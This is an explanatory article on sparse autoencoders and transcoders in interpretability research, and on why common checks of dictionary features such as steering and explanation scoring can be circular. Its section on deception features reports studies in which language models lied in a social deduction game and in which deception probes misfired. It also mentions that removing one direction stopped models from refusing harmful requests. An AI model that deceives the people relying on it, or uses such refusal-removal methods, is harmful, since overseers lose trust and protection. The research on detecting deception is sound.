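# Circular validation of sparse dictionary features, and what evidence from outside the dictionary would be

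## What is a sparse dictionary, and how are its features checked?

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, a sparse dictionary is a learned list of directions, called features, that lets researchers write a network's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from the list. Many features seem to correspond to something a person can name, such as a bridge, a programming error or flattery. Researchers use them to describe what a language model represents, to trace how it arrives at an answer and to change its behaviour. Training a dictionary does not show that its features are fit for any of these uses, so researchers check them afterwards. But the usual checks rely on the same dictionary they are meant to test, so a good result may be partly due to how training found the features. The size of this effect varies between checks.

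### Activations and superposition

A transformer, a common type of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's internal state for a token is a list of numbers called the activation vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, so the vector halfway through the network is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

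Most individual neurons inside the MLP are hard to describe simply, although they are the obvious units to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

One explanation combines two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the length of the activation vector along that direction gives the concept's strength. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network represents more concepts than the space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, an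 active concept makes others look slightly active too, which is called interference. If concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, interference is rare enough for the network to tolerate.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in very small networks. They trained a model to store five made-up input features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the model stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

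Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and the question is still open. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact. Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one input, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on two of the inputs, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives the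 lower loss, though nothing in the example is in superposition. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary methods can return interpretable features even without superposition, so finding such features does not confirm the hypothesis that motivated the search.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a network stores many sparse concepts as directions, then finding them is a sparse dictionary learning problem, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out. The task is to find a set of directions such that any given activation vector is a weighted sum of a few of them. Neuroscientists were already applying sparse dictionary learning to natural images in the 1990s.

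A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that solves the problem approximately. It takes an activation vector x and computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix W_enc belongs to one feature, and multiplying it by x measures how strongly x points along that row. The function f is often ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting list z holds every feature's activity and is much longer than x. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is a feature's decoder direction, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, weighted by the activities in z, plus a constant vector b_dec.

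Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise, on average over a large number of activation vectors,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the activities weighted by λ. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but small changes in the activities usually leave the count unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient for training. An SAE could reduce the sum without becoming sparser by making every activity tiny and every decoder direction long. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder directions or including that length in the penalty. Newer designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activities, and a JumpReLU SAE sets to zero any activity below a threshold learned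 for that feature.

A toy example with two dimensions and three features shows the arithmetic. The decoder directions are (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), and the encoder uses the same three vectors as its rows. Both constants are zero, and the activation vector is x = (2, 0.5).

- Encoding: the three products are 2, −0.8 and −1.6. ReLU removes the negative ones, so z = (2, 0, 0).
- Rebuilding: 2 × (1, 0) gives x̂ = (2, 0).
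- Loss: the reconstruction misses by (0, 0.5), a squared error of 0.25. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2, for a total of 0.45.

Three features share two dimensions here, and the description is still short and fairly accurate. It is less accurate when two features are present together. Adding the first two directions, each with strength 2, gives x = (0.8, 1.6). The encoder now returns z = (0.8, 0.8, 0) instead of (2, 2, 0), because the two directions partly cancel, and the reconstruction is (0.32, 0.64), much shorter than x. A trained encoder can reduce this problem because its rows can differ from the decoder directions. Still, the example shows why the method relies on few features being active at once.

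Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues started with a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. They chose SAEs partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself can't access, whereas an SAE is built much like an MLP layer and should have similar abilities. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, using three dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of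 10 million tokens.

### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes the network's state at one point. It leaves out how the network got from one state to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, turned to a dictionary that covers the step itself. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but a different target. It receives the vector x that goes into an MLP and tries to predict the vector y that comes out:

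z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

A transcoder is in effect a wider MLP with few active units, trained to imitate the original MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability to humans.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the imitation to all the MLPs of a network together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give every layer its own features, which take their input from the residual stream at that layer. A feature can then contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one, with a separate decoder direction for each. Writing z(k) for the activities of the features at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

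ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) z(1) + W(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

where W(k→ℓ) holds the decoder directions that lead from layer k to layer ℓ. The loss adds up the squared errors of all the layers. Its sparsity penalty passes each feature's activity, multiplied by the overall size of its decoder directions, through a function that levels off (the hyperbolic tangent), so that a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one.

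CLTs give simpler explanations because they can represent a concept that persists through ten layers as one feature, while separate transcoders for each layer may represent it as ten. They are also larger, and a network of 30 layers needs 30 encoders and 465 decoders. Barez and colleagues put the training time of CLTs for Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, at about 3,844 hours on an H100 chip. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained had 30 million features, for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The design is still changing, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) proposes a way to divide a fixed number of active features among the layers.

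### What the training leaves out

All these losses contain a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, and neither term measures what a feature means. In the toy example, the loss would be 0.45 whether the direction (1, 0) stood for "bridge", a mix of unrelated things or nothing. The loss also doesn't measure how the network computes. An SAE gets a low loss by reconstructing the activations, regardless of which parts of them the later layers use. A transcoder's loss is more closely tied to the network's computation because the transcoder has to reproduce an MLP's output, but the loss doesn't depend on whether it computes that output the same way the MLP does.

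Researchers therefore also assume that a sparse dictionary that reconstructs well will have decoder directions that line up with the network's true features, meaning the units that the superposition hypothesis attributes to the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe this as a fundamental premise of the method in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The premise is easy to take for granted because the literature uses the word "feature" both for these units and for the entries of a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues, however, left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, although they thought that the recurrence of similar features in different models pointed towards the former.

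They also found no satisfactory number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, as test error does elsewhere in machine learning. Templeton and colleagues had no gold standard either. They used the training loss to choose between dictionaries because a low loss tended to go with interpretable features, but they called it only a proxy for what they cared about.

Bricken and colleagues pointed out that SAE training does not use a decoder direction's effects on the model's output. Those effects can therefore serve as a kind of validation afterwards.

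### The three usual checks

Steering is the check that uses those effects most directly. A researcher raises or lowers a feature's activity while the model is running, which pushes the activation vector along that feature's decoder direction, and checks whether the output changes as the feature's description suggests. The best-known case is a feature from the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of the bridge, though the dictionary's training data contained only text. Templeton and colleagues fixed its activity at ten times its highest observed value. When asked about its physical form, the model ordinarily answered that it had none, but with the feature turned up it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

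Anthropic then put the altered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the model recommended spending $10 on the bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor retrained it.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) states that the purpose of the original steering experiments was to verify feature interpretations. In its announcement of the research, Anthropic wrote that the resulting changes in behaviour validated the features' causal role, and concluded that the features were likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world. Templeton and colleagues are more guarded in the research paper's abstract, where they say that they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture the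 model's computations.

Another check tests how features work together. Researchers build a "replacement model" by substituting transcoder features for the network's MLPs. They then draw an attribution graph of how the active features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original, so they also push the original network's activations along a feature's direction and test whether the other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

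Dictionaries with millions of entries are too large for people to examine one by one, so language models also write and grade the descriptions. One model is given passages on which a feature is active and writes an explanation, and a model then uses this explanation to predict where the feature will be active in held-out text. The explanation is scored on how accurate these predictions are. In other scoring methods, a model picks out the passages or words on which the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to explain and predict the activity of 100 randomly chosen features and 100 randomly chosen neurons, and the features scored significantly higher on average. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a feature can be easy to describe, and so score highly, without playing any part in what the network does.

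## When is a check circular?

A good result supports a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. If a feature would pass a test whether or not its description was right, passing is no evidence for the description. A check is circular when the way researchers found the feature or built the test makes a good result likely even if the claim is false. The circularity is complete if those choices guarantee a good result, but more often it is partial and they only inflate the result.

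Suppose 95% of features with correct descriptions pass a test. If 95% of features with wrong descriptions also pass, a pass doesn't change the odds that a description is correct. If half of them pass, a pass multiplies the odds by 1.9, and if only 5% do, by 19. The pass rate for correct descriptions is 95% in all three cases, so a high pass rate among promising features can't show how good a test is.

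A check can be circular in three main ways. Its algebra may guarantee the result, it may confirm a claim with the same data that suggested the claim, or it may share an assumption with the method that found the feature.

### Results that follow from algebra

Some results hold whatever the network does. When Ameisen and colleagues study a single prompt, they use a "local" version of the replacement model, which adds back the part of each MLP's output that the transcoders missed. If the true output is y and the transcoders predict ŷ, the missing part is y − ŷ, and the total is

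ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

The local model therefore matches the network exactly on that prompt, and would do so even if ŷ came from random features. The match is useful for the analysis that follows, but it is not evidence that the features are right. Part of the result of steering is also guaranteed. Adding a feature's decoder direction normally raises that feature's own measured activity, because its encoder points in a similar direction. Effects later in the network are not guaranteed in this way.

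### Double dipping

Neuroscientists have studied the second source closely. A brain scan measures activity at around 100,000 small volumes called voxels, and researchers usually select a few for detailed analysis. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned against "double dipping", or using the same data to select measurements and then to test them. Selection favours measurements in which noise happens to support the effect being sought, and the same noise is still present in the data used for the test. They suggest calculating how often the same search would find an effect as strong as the one observed if the data contained only noise.

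In a large dictionary, some features may fit a small set of texts by chance. Imagine a dictionary with 1,048,576 features, each active on a random half of all texts, regardless of content. A researcher has ten deceptive texts and ten honest ones, and looks for a feature that is active on all the deceptive texts and none of the honest ones. The chance that any given feature fits is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, so on average one feature will fit perfectly. That feature will score 20 out of 20 if it is tested again on the same texts, but only about 10 out of 20 on new ones. Features in actual dictionaries are active much more rarely and not at random, so the numbers would differ, but the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features to search. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) makes the related criticism that researchers currently test thousands of features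 without controlling the proportion of false discoveries.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed that a check can be circular even when a classifier is tested on data it wasn't trained on. Their data came from people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team used all the data to select voxels that responded differently in different conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs of the experiment and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and it did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

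The team had split the data too late, after already using the test runs to help choose the voxels. When they chose voxels without those runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so the circular analysis had produced that effect. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained statistically significant, so that effect was real but had been exaggerated.

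A smaller distortion can still matter. The team simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B, and selected voxels by comparing A with a third condition. When they then tested the same data for a difference between A and B, they found a significant difference in 20 of 100 runs, whereas a correct test would find one in about five. They also found at least one analysis of this general kind in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Some of the papers' claims did not depend on the distorted result, and some distortions were probably small, so the team did not conclude that the main claims of all these papers were wrong.

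The standard remedy for circularity is to use fresh data, which for a dictionary feature means choosing and describing it on one set of texts and testing it on another.

### Shared assumptions

New data do not help if the test and the feature depend on the same assumption. Every entry in a sparse dictionary is a direction, and steering adds a direction. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, so its basic unit is a two-dimensional plane. A dictionary would still return single directions, perhaps one for each day, and adding the "Tuesday" direction could still make the model talk about Tuesday. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that the network's units are single directions.

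Training and test data can also share a flaw, even when no text appears in both. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined eight probes for truth, lying or deception. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property from a model's activations. Some of the eight were trained on data in which the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, was enough to predict whether an answer was honest. A probe that had learned only to recognise the prompt would pass a test on any number of new examples made in the same way.

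The team therefore built tests that separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one of them, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, 13, appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, while the false answer, 11, appears in square brackets, which follows it. A probe that tracks obedience instead of truth labels 11 as true and 13 as false. Two similar tests separated truth from how likely the model was to give an answer, and from the beliefs of a character the model was playing. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, which the team trained on facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three, so it was possible to pass them.

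### Four claims about a feature

How likely a result would be if the claim were false depends on which claim is at stake. Researchers make at least four kinds of claim about features, and each goes further than the one before:

- Label: the description fits the feature's activity.
- Effect: pushing the network's activations along the feature's direction can change its behaviour in the way the description suggests.
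- Use: the network itself computes with the feature when nobody intervenes.
- Uniqueness: the feature is the network's own unit, and not one of many equally good ways to divide up its activity.

One experiment can be strong evidence for one of these claims and almost no evidence for another. When Templeton and colleagues turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude 3 Sonnet said that it was the bridge. This strongly supports the effect claim, because that answer would have been very unlikely if the feature's direction had no bridge-related effect. But it provides almost no support for the uniqueness claim. If a slightly different dictionary contained a slightly different bridge direction, pushing along either one could have produced the same answer.

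Evidence for a label doesn't establish an effect either. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observing a network's activity on ordinary prompts does not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose that the second coordinate is 1 in every activation vector on record, and that the network's output always equals the first coordinate. Two rules fit these records equally well:

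output = x₁

output = x₁ + 10(x₂ − 1)

If we push the activation one unit along the second axis, the output stays the same under one rule and rises by 10 under the other. We can't determine from the records which will happen, because they contain no variation along that axis.

The problem is also large in practice. Guo and colleagues removed single features in four pairings of a language model with an SAE and measured how the model's confidence in an answer changed. Predictions from a linear probe, which relied on how each feature's activity had varied with the output, got the direction of the change right in 17–35% of cases. Predictions from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in activations, got it right in 91–97%. The probe was at a disadvantage because it read only the last token position and predicted no change if the feature was never active there.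 In an example they chose afterwards as an illustration, the model completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that the observational method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

### A "deception" feature

The difference between the claims is easiest to see with a feature that matters for safety. Suppose a language model reads the passages that most activate a feature and labels the feature "deception".

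Suppose a feature is labelled "deception" because the passages that activate it involve deception. Its activity on those passages doesn't confirm the label, because the label was written to describe them. Activity on new deceptive passages is better evidence, since it makes a chance match unlikely. But a feature for secrecy, villains or role-play would often be active on the same passages. To rule these out, researchers need cases that lack deception but contain what usually accompanies it, such as sarcasm or a lying character in a novel.

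*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on two deception probes. In some cases, a model made false statements openly, as sarcasm, in a game of "wrong answers only", or in the role of an alien or a medieval peasant. In others, it recited or translated someone else's deceptive line. The probes often classified these harmless outputs as deceptive. Neither probe was a dictionary feature, but a feature labelled "deception" would have to pass the same test.

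Such a test also needs a definition of deception that does not come from the feature. Gupta and colleagues, for example, define deception as outputs that systematically make an evaluator less accurate about the truth. Obvious sarcasm does not meet this definition, whether or not the feature activates on it.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) started from the behaviour and then looked at the features. They had models play a secret leader in a social deduction game, where the other players demand to know the leader's identity. All 38 models lied at least once. When the team examined such lies with a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most examples. Of the features they expected to respond, only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. This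 counts against the two deception labels if "deception" means the act of deceiving, although the features may still respond to writing about deception. The samples were small, and the team calls its findings preliminary.

DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model kept lying about its role in a game whether they turned the features up or down. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method could change its output.

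*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports an effect in the same model. The average score on a truthfulness benchmark was 0.44 with deception-related features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. The score did not come from the dictionary, so the experiment could easily have failed. But it compares two altered versions of the model, so the difference alone doesn't show that suppression makes the unaltered model more truthful. Answering factual questions and lying to win a game are also different behaviours, and a feature may affect only one of them. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise found that directions good for detecting deception were not always good for controlling it.

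Pushing a feature far beyond its normal range shows how the network responds to an unusual input, but the network might respond even if it never uses the feature in normal operation. A better test is to remove the feature's contribution while the model is deceiving someone and the feature is at its ordinary strength. If the network uses the feature to deceive, deception should become rarer, while fiction, sarcasm and general ability should remain intact. Gupta and colleagues describe a precedent involving refusal. When researchers removed a single direction from several open models, the models stopped refusing harmful requests but scored about the same on general benchmarks.

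**Uniqueness.** A feature could pass all of these tests and still not be a unit the network itself uses. One dictionary might have a single feature for deception, while another has separate features for inventing facts and for leaving them out. All three features could have accurate labels and real effects, and removing any one of them could reduce deception. Choosing between the dictionaries requires evidence about whether the network itself uses one unit or two for deception. Whether agreement between dictionaries provides that evidence is a separate question.

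### Does the instrument create what it measures?

Mechanistic Validity, a 2026 online framework for judging claims about mechanisms in neural networks, makes the charge of circularity most directly. One of its five kinds of validity is construct validity, an idea from psychological testing about whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. The framework's *Case Study* of SAE features lists six predictions that should hold if a feature's label is right. One is that the feature is active on inputs that match its label. The *Case Study* calls this prediction "circular" when the evidence is the feature's top examples, because the label came from those examples. Another is that the feature stays inactive on related inputs that do not match, which the *Case Study* marks "rarely tested".

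The case study rates SAE features as a class near the bottom of its scale, with the strongest individual features somewhat higher. It accepts that many features may be real; its objection is that the evidence is missing. The framework organises existing methods and adds no experiments, so these judgements are one group's reading of the literature. Some details are also imprecise. For example, the case study describes output as incoherent at ten times a feature's typical activity or more, citing the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but Templeton and colleagues got a coherent answer with that feature turned up even further.

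Its broadest objection is that training an SAE creates the features that researchers then measure, whereas probes and circuits measure properties that were already in the model. This overstates the contrast with probes, because researchers train probes too, and the lie-detection results show that a probe can end up measuring a by-product of its training data.

The objection is correct that training determines which directions appear in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of very different sizes on the same small model, so the number of features was partly their choice. But training does not determine everything about a feature. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on pictures, though nothing in the training objective required it to be.

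A defender of SAEs can add that every instrument has assumptions built into it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues accept this about neuroscience. They cite Kant's remark that science forces nature to answer specific questions, and add that a circular analysis forces the answers too. They use a bar graph to separate harmless assumptions from harmful ones. The experimenter's choice of conditions determines which bars appear, but their heights should depend only on the data.

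A dictionary chooses which directions researchers test. That is harmless for the effect claim, because the network still determines how much its output changes when researchers push along a given direction. It is mostly harmless for the label claim, as long as the test includes new texts and close alternatives. But the circularity objection applies in full to the uniqueness claim, that the network's activity divides into these units, because the dictionary supplied that division.

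### What the dictionary supplies in each check

Every check needs a hypothesis and a measurement, and most also need an intervention. The more of these the dictionary supplies, the more of the result may be fixed in advance. The dictionary's role is easy to overlook in explanation scoring, because a separate language model makes the predictions. For example, a prompt reproduced in *C²R* (2026) gives a language model 15 short passages and a description of a feature, such as words for round shapes. The model has to list the passages on which the feature should be active, but the dictionary determines the correct answers, since they are the passages on which the feature is active.

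| Check | Hypothesis | Intervention | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | A description based on texts where the feature is active | A push along the feature's own decoder direction | The network's output, which a person or a language model compares with the description |
| Attribution graph | Influences between features, calculated in the replacement model | A push on the original network along a feature's decoder direction | The activity of other features, according to the dictionary's encoders, and the network's output |
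| Explanation score | A description based on texts where the feature is active | None | The feature's activity on held-out text, according to its own encoder, compared with a language model's predictions |

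## What does steering along a feature's own direction show?

Steering relies more on the network's own computation than the other usual checks do, but part of the result is still fixed in advance. The size of that part depends on where researchers measure the effect and how strongly they steer.

### The procedure

A researcher picks a feature j and runs the network on a prompt. At the dictionary's layer, the researcher replaces the activation vector h with

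h + αd_j

where d_j is the feature's decoder direction, usually scaled to length 1, and α is the dose. The later layers then run as they normally would, and the researcher compares the output with that of an ordinary run. To remove a feature instead, the researcher subtracts its current contribution, z_j d_j, where z_j is its activity at that point.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a typical check. Researchers sample 300 features from each dictionary, have a language model label them, and add 5d_j to the activations while the network responds to three prompts. GPT-5.1 then rates from 1 to 5 whether the steered text is more or less related to the label than unsteered text. A 3 means no difference, and a 4 or 5 counts as success.

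### What the algebra guarantees

One effect is certain if researchers read the feature's activity at the same layer where they steer. Write e_j for the feature's row of W_enc and b_j for its constant in b_enc. After steering, the feature's pre-activation, meaning its value before ReLU or a threshold, is

e_j·(h + αd_j) + b_j = (e_j·h + b_j) + α(e_j·d_j)

so it has changed by exactly α(e_j·d_j), whatever the network has learned. In a trained SAE, e_j·d_j is normally positive. A random vector that served as both encoder and decoder would pass this check too.

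Take the toy dictionary with directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), which are also its encoder rows, and the activation h = (2, 0.5). Steering along the second direction with a dose of 5 gives

(2, 0.5) + 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1, 4.5)

The second feature's pre-activation rises by 5, from −0.8 to 4.2, and its activity rises from 0 to 4.2. The first feature's pre-activation falls by 3, from 2 to −1, so its activity drops to 0. This calculation involves no network, though a researcher might conclude from it that the second feature suppresses the first. With a dose of 0.5, the second feature's pre-activation would reach only −0.3 and its activity would stay at 0, so its activity is guaranteed to rise only when the dose is large enough.

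Steering also has an effect on the output that needs no help from the later layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so αd_j is still part of the total at the end. The network then gives every token t a score, called a logit, by multiplying the final vector by a vector u_t that belongs to the token, and it converts the logits into probabilities. Leaving aside a normalisation step just before this, steering adds α(u_t·d_j) to the logit of token t through this direct path. Here is an invented example with three tokens and a dose of 10:

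| Token | u_t·d_j | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 0.4 | 1 | 1.7% | 5 | 66.5% |
| river | 0.1 | 2 | 4.7% | 3 | 9.0% |
| the | −0.1 | 5 | 93.6% | 4 | 24.5% |

"Bridge" becomes the most likely token even though the later layers haven't reacted to the push. With a dose of 1, its probability would rise only to 2.8%. The direct contribution is always there, but it doesn't guarantee the final result, because normalisation can shrink it and later layers can cancel it.

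Researchers often summarise a feature by listing the tokens with the largest u_t·d_j (the logit lens). If they take the label from this list and then count how often the listed words appear in steered text, the test is largely circular, because the label and the count both depend on u_t·d_j. Labels written from activating texts can overlap with the list too. A feature that is active just before the word "bridge" may be labelled "bridge" and may also promote the word directly. To measure how much of the steering effect is direct, researchers could subtract the added αd_j just before the network computes its logits. Any change that remained would have come through the later layers.

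### Features that read and features that write

The parts of the result that can go wrong are the ones the algebra doesn't determine: how the later layers respond, whether they respond at all to a push no larger than the feature's ordinary activity, whether unrelated behaviour stays the same, and what removing the feature does.

Steering tests often go wrong, partly because features differ in what they are good for. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features from output features in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. An input feature is active on the same tokens that the logit lens lists for it. An output feature makes its listed tokens more probable when researchers amplify it. The team scored 100 features per layer in two sizes of Gemma 2. Input features were common in the first half of the network and output features in the last third, and few features scored highly on both.

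For example, a feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary", and the logit lens also gave forms of "primary". Turning the feature up moderately had little effect on the model's story about a woman. Turning it up further made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". In contrast, when a layer 22 feature whose listed tokens were forms of "hair" was turned up by the right amount, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

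Arad and colleagues count the first case as a failure, which is reasonable if the goal is to control the model. But "school" is arguably more informative than "hair" about what the feature means. The direct path favours "primary" in the first case and "hair" in the second, so only "school" requires the later layers to have used the push as information about the preceding word.

Their main measure of steering is also partly circular. They find output features by steering along each feature on a neutral prompt and checking whether the 20 tokens from the logit lens become more probable. They then measure success by counting how often the same 20 tokens appear in generated text. Keeping only the features with the highest output scores raised this count from about 0.5 or 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4, but we should expect features chosen for promoting certain tokens to produce more of them.

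In a second, more independent test, a language model judged whether a described concept appeared in fluent and relevant text. On a scale from 0 to 2, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Those are gains of about 1.9 and 1.2 times over the team's own unfiltered features. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of two to three times because it uses lower scores that an earlier study reported for unfiltered features as the baseline.

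The same data contain good evidence that steering can fail. About 60% of the features had output scores below 0.01, even though the steering strength was ten times the highest feature activity on the prompt. The direct path favoured the listed tokens in every case, but in most cases steering barely made them more likely.

### Does a good label predict good steering?

If steering only returned what the label already contained, dictionaries with better labels should also steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* on 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They calculated an explanation score for each SAE and then steered with 100 of its features. A language model rated the results from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency, and a zero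 on any rating made the combined score zero. They chose the best steering strength on five instructions and measured the combined score on five others.

The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298. For two SAEs picked at random, the one with better descriptions also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the SAEs with about 50 active features per token. Steering was weak overall, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2.

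The team then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering scores rose to between 0.29 and 0.40, and their correlation with explanation scores fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the gain may come from selection, because the team tried several subsets of features and kept the best one for each SAE. The study also compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether a well-described feature steers better than a badly described one in the same dictionary. It does show that steering measures something that explanation scores mostly don't. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a related result, that choosing individual features by how well their activity correlates with a behaviour is not the best way to find ones that steer it.

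Labels can also mislead researchers about what successful steering has done. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's basic steering experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs, and many worked. When they turned up one coffee feature, the model named coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink. But another feature, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When they turned it down and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket", which suggests that the feature responds to the letters "coff" rather than to the drink.

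Steering exposed the wrong label here because the team chose a prompt on which a feature for "coff" and a feature for coffee would have different effects. On prompts about breakfast, the two could have looked the same. Two other features had the same label, and all three steered the model differently.

### The case for steering

Defenders of steering can point out that the dictionary plays no part after the researcher has added αd_j. The original network, with its weights unchanged, computes everything downstream. Its behavior may not change, as happened when DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted Llama's deception-related features, or it may produce nonsense. Because steering can fail in these ways, a success provides evidence that training the dictionary did not.

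The choice of direction is also less suspicious than it may seem, because SAE training ignores what a direction does to the output, so nobody has optimised the direction to pass the test. If a label written in advance predicts what the model will start to talk about, as it did with the Golden Gate Bridge, the label has passed a test it could well have failed.

Fluent text is weaker evidence that the later layers used the steering vector as meaningful input. Once the direct path has made a model write "Golden", the model will normally continue sensibly, as it would if a user had typed the word. The "school" example does not have this problem, and neither would any effect that remained after researchers subtracted the direct contribution.

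The defence holds for the claim that a direction can change behaviour, but researchers need more support to claim that the network itself uses the direction.

### Effects the network never uses

Suppose a neuron in a later layer fires only when the activation extends more than 12 units along d_j. On ordinary text the activation never extends beyond 10, so the neuron never fires. Adding 15d_j may switch the neuron on, and if the neuron happens to promote talk of bridges, the model will talk about bridges. The effect is real, but it isn't evidence of how the model normally comes to mention a bridge.

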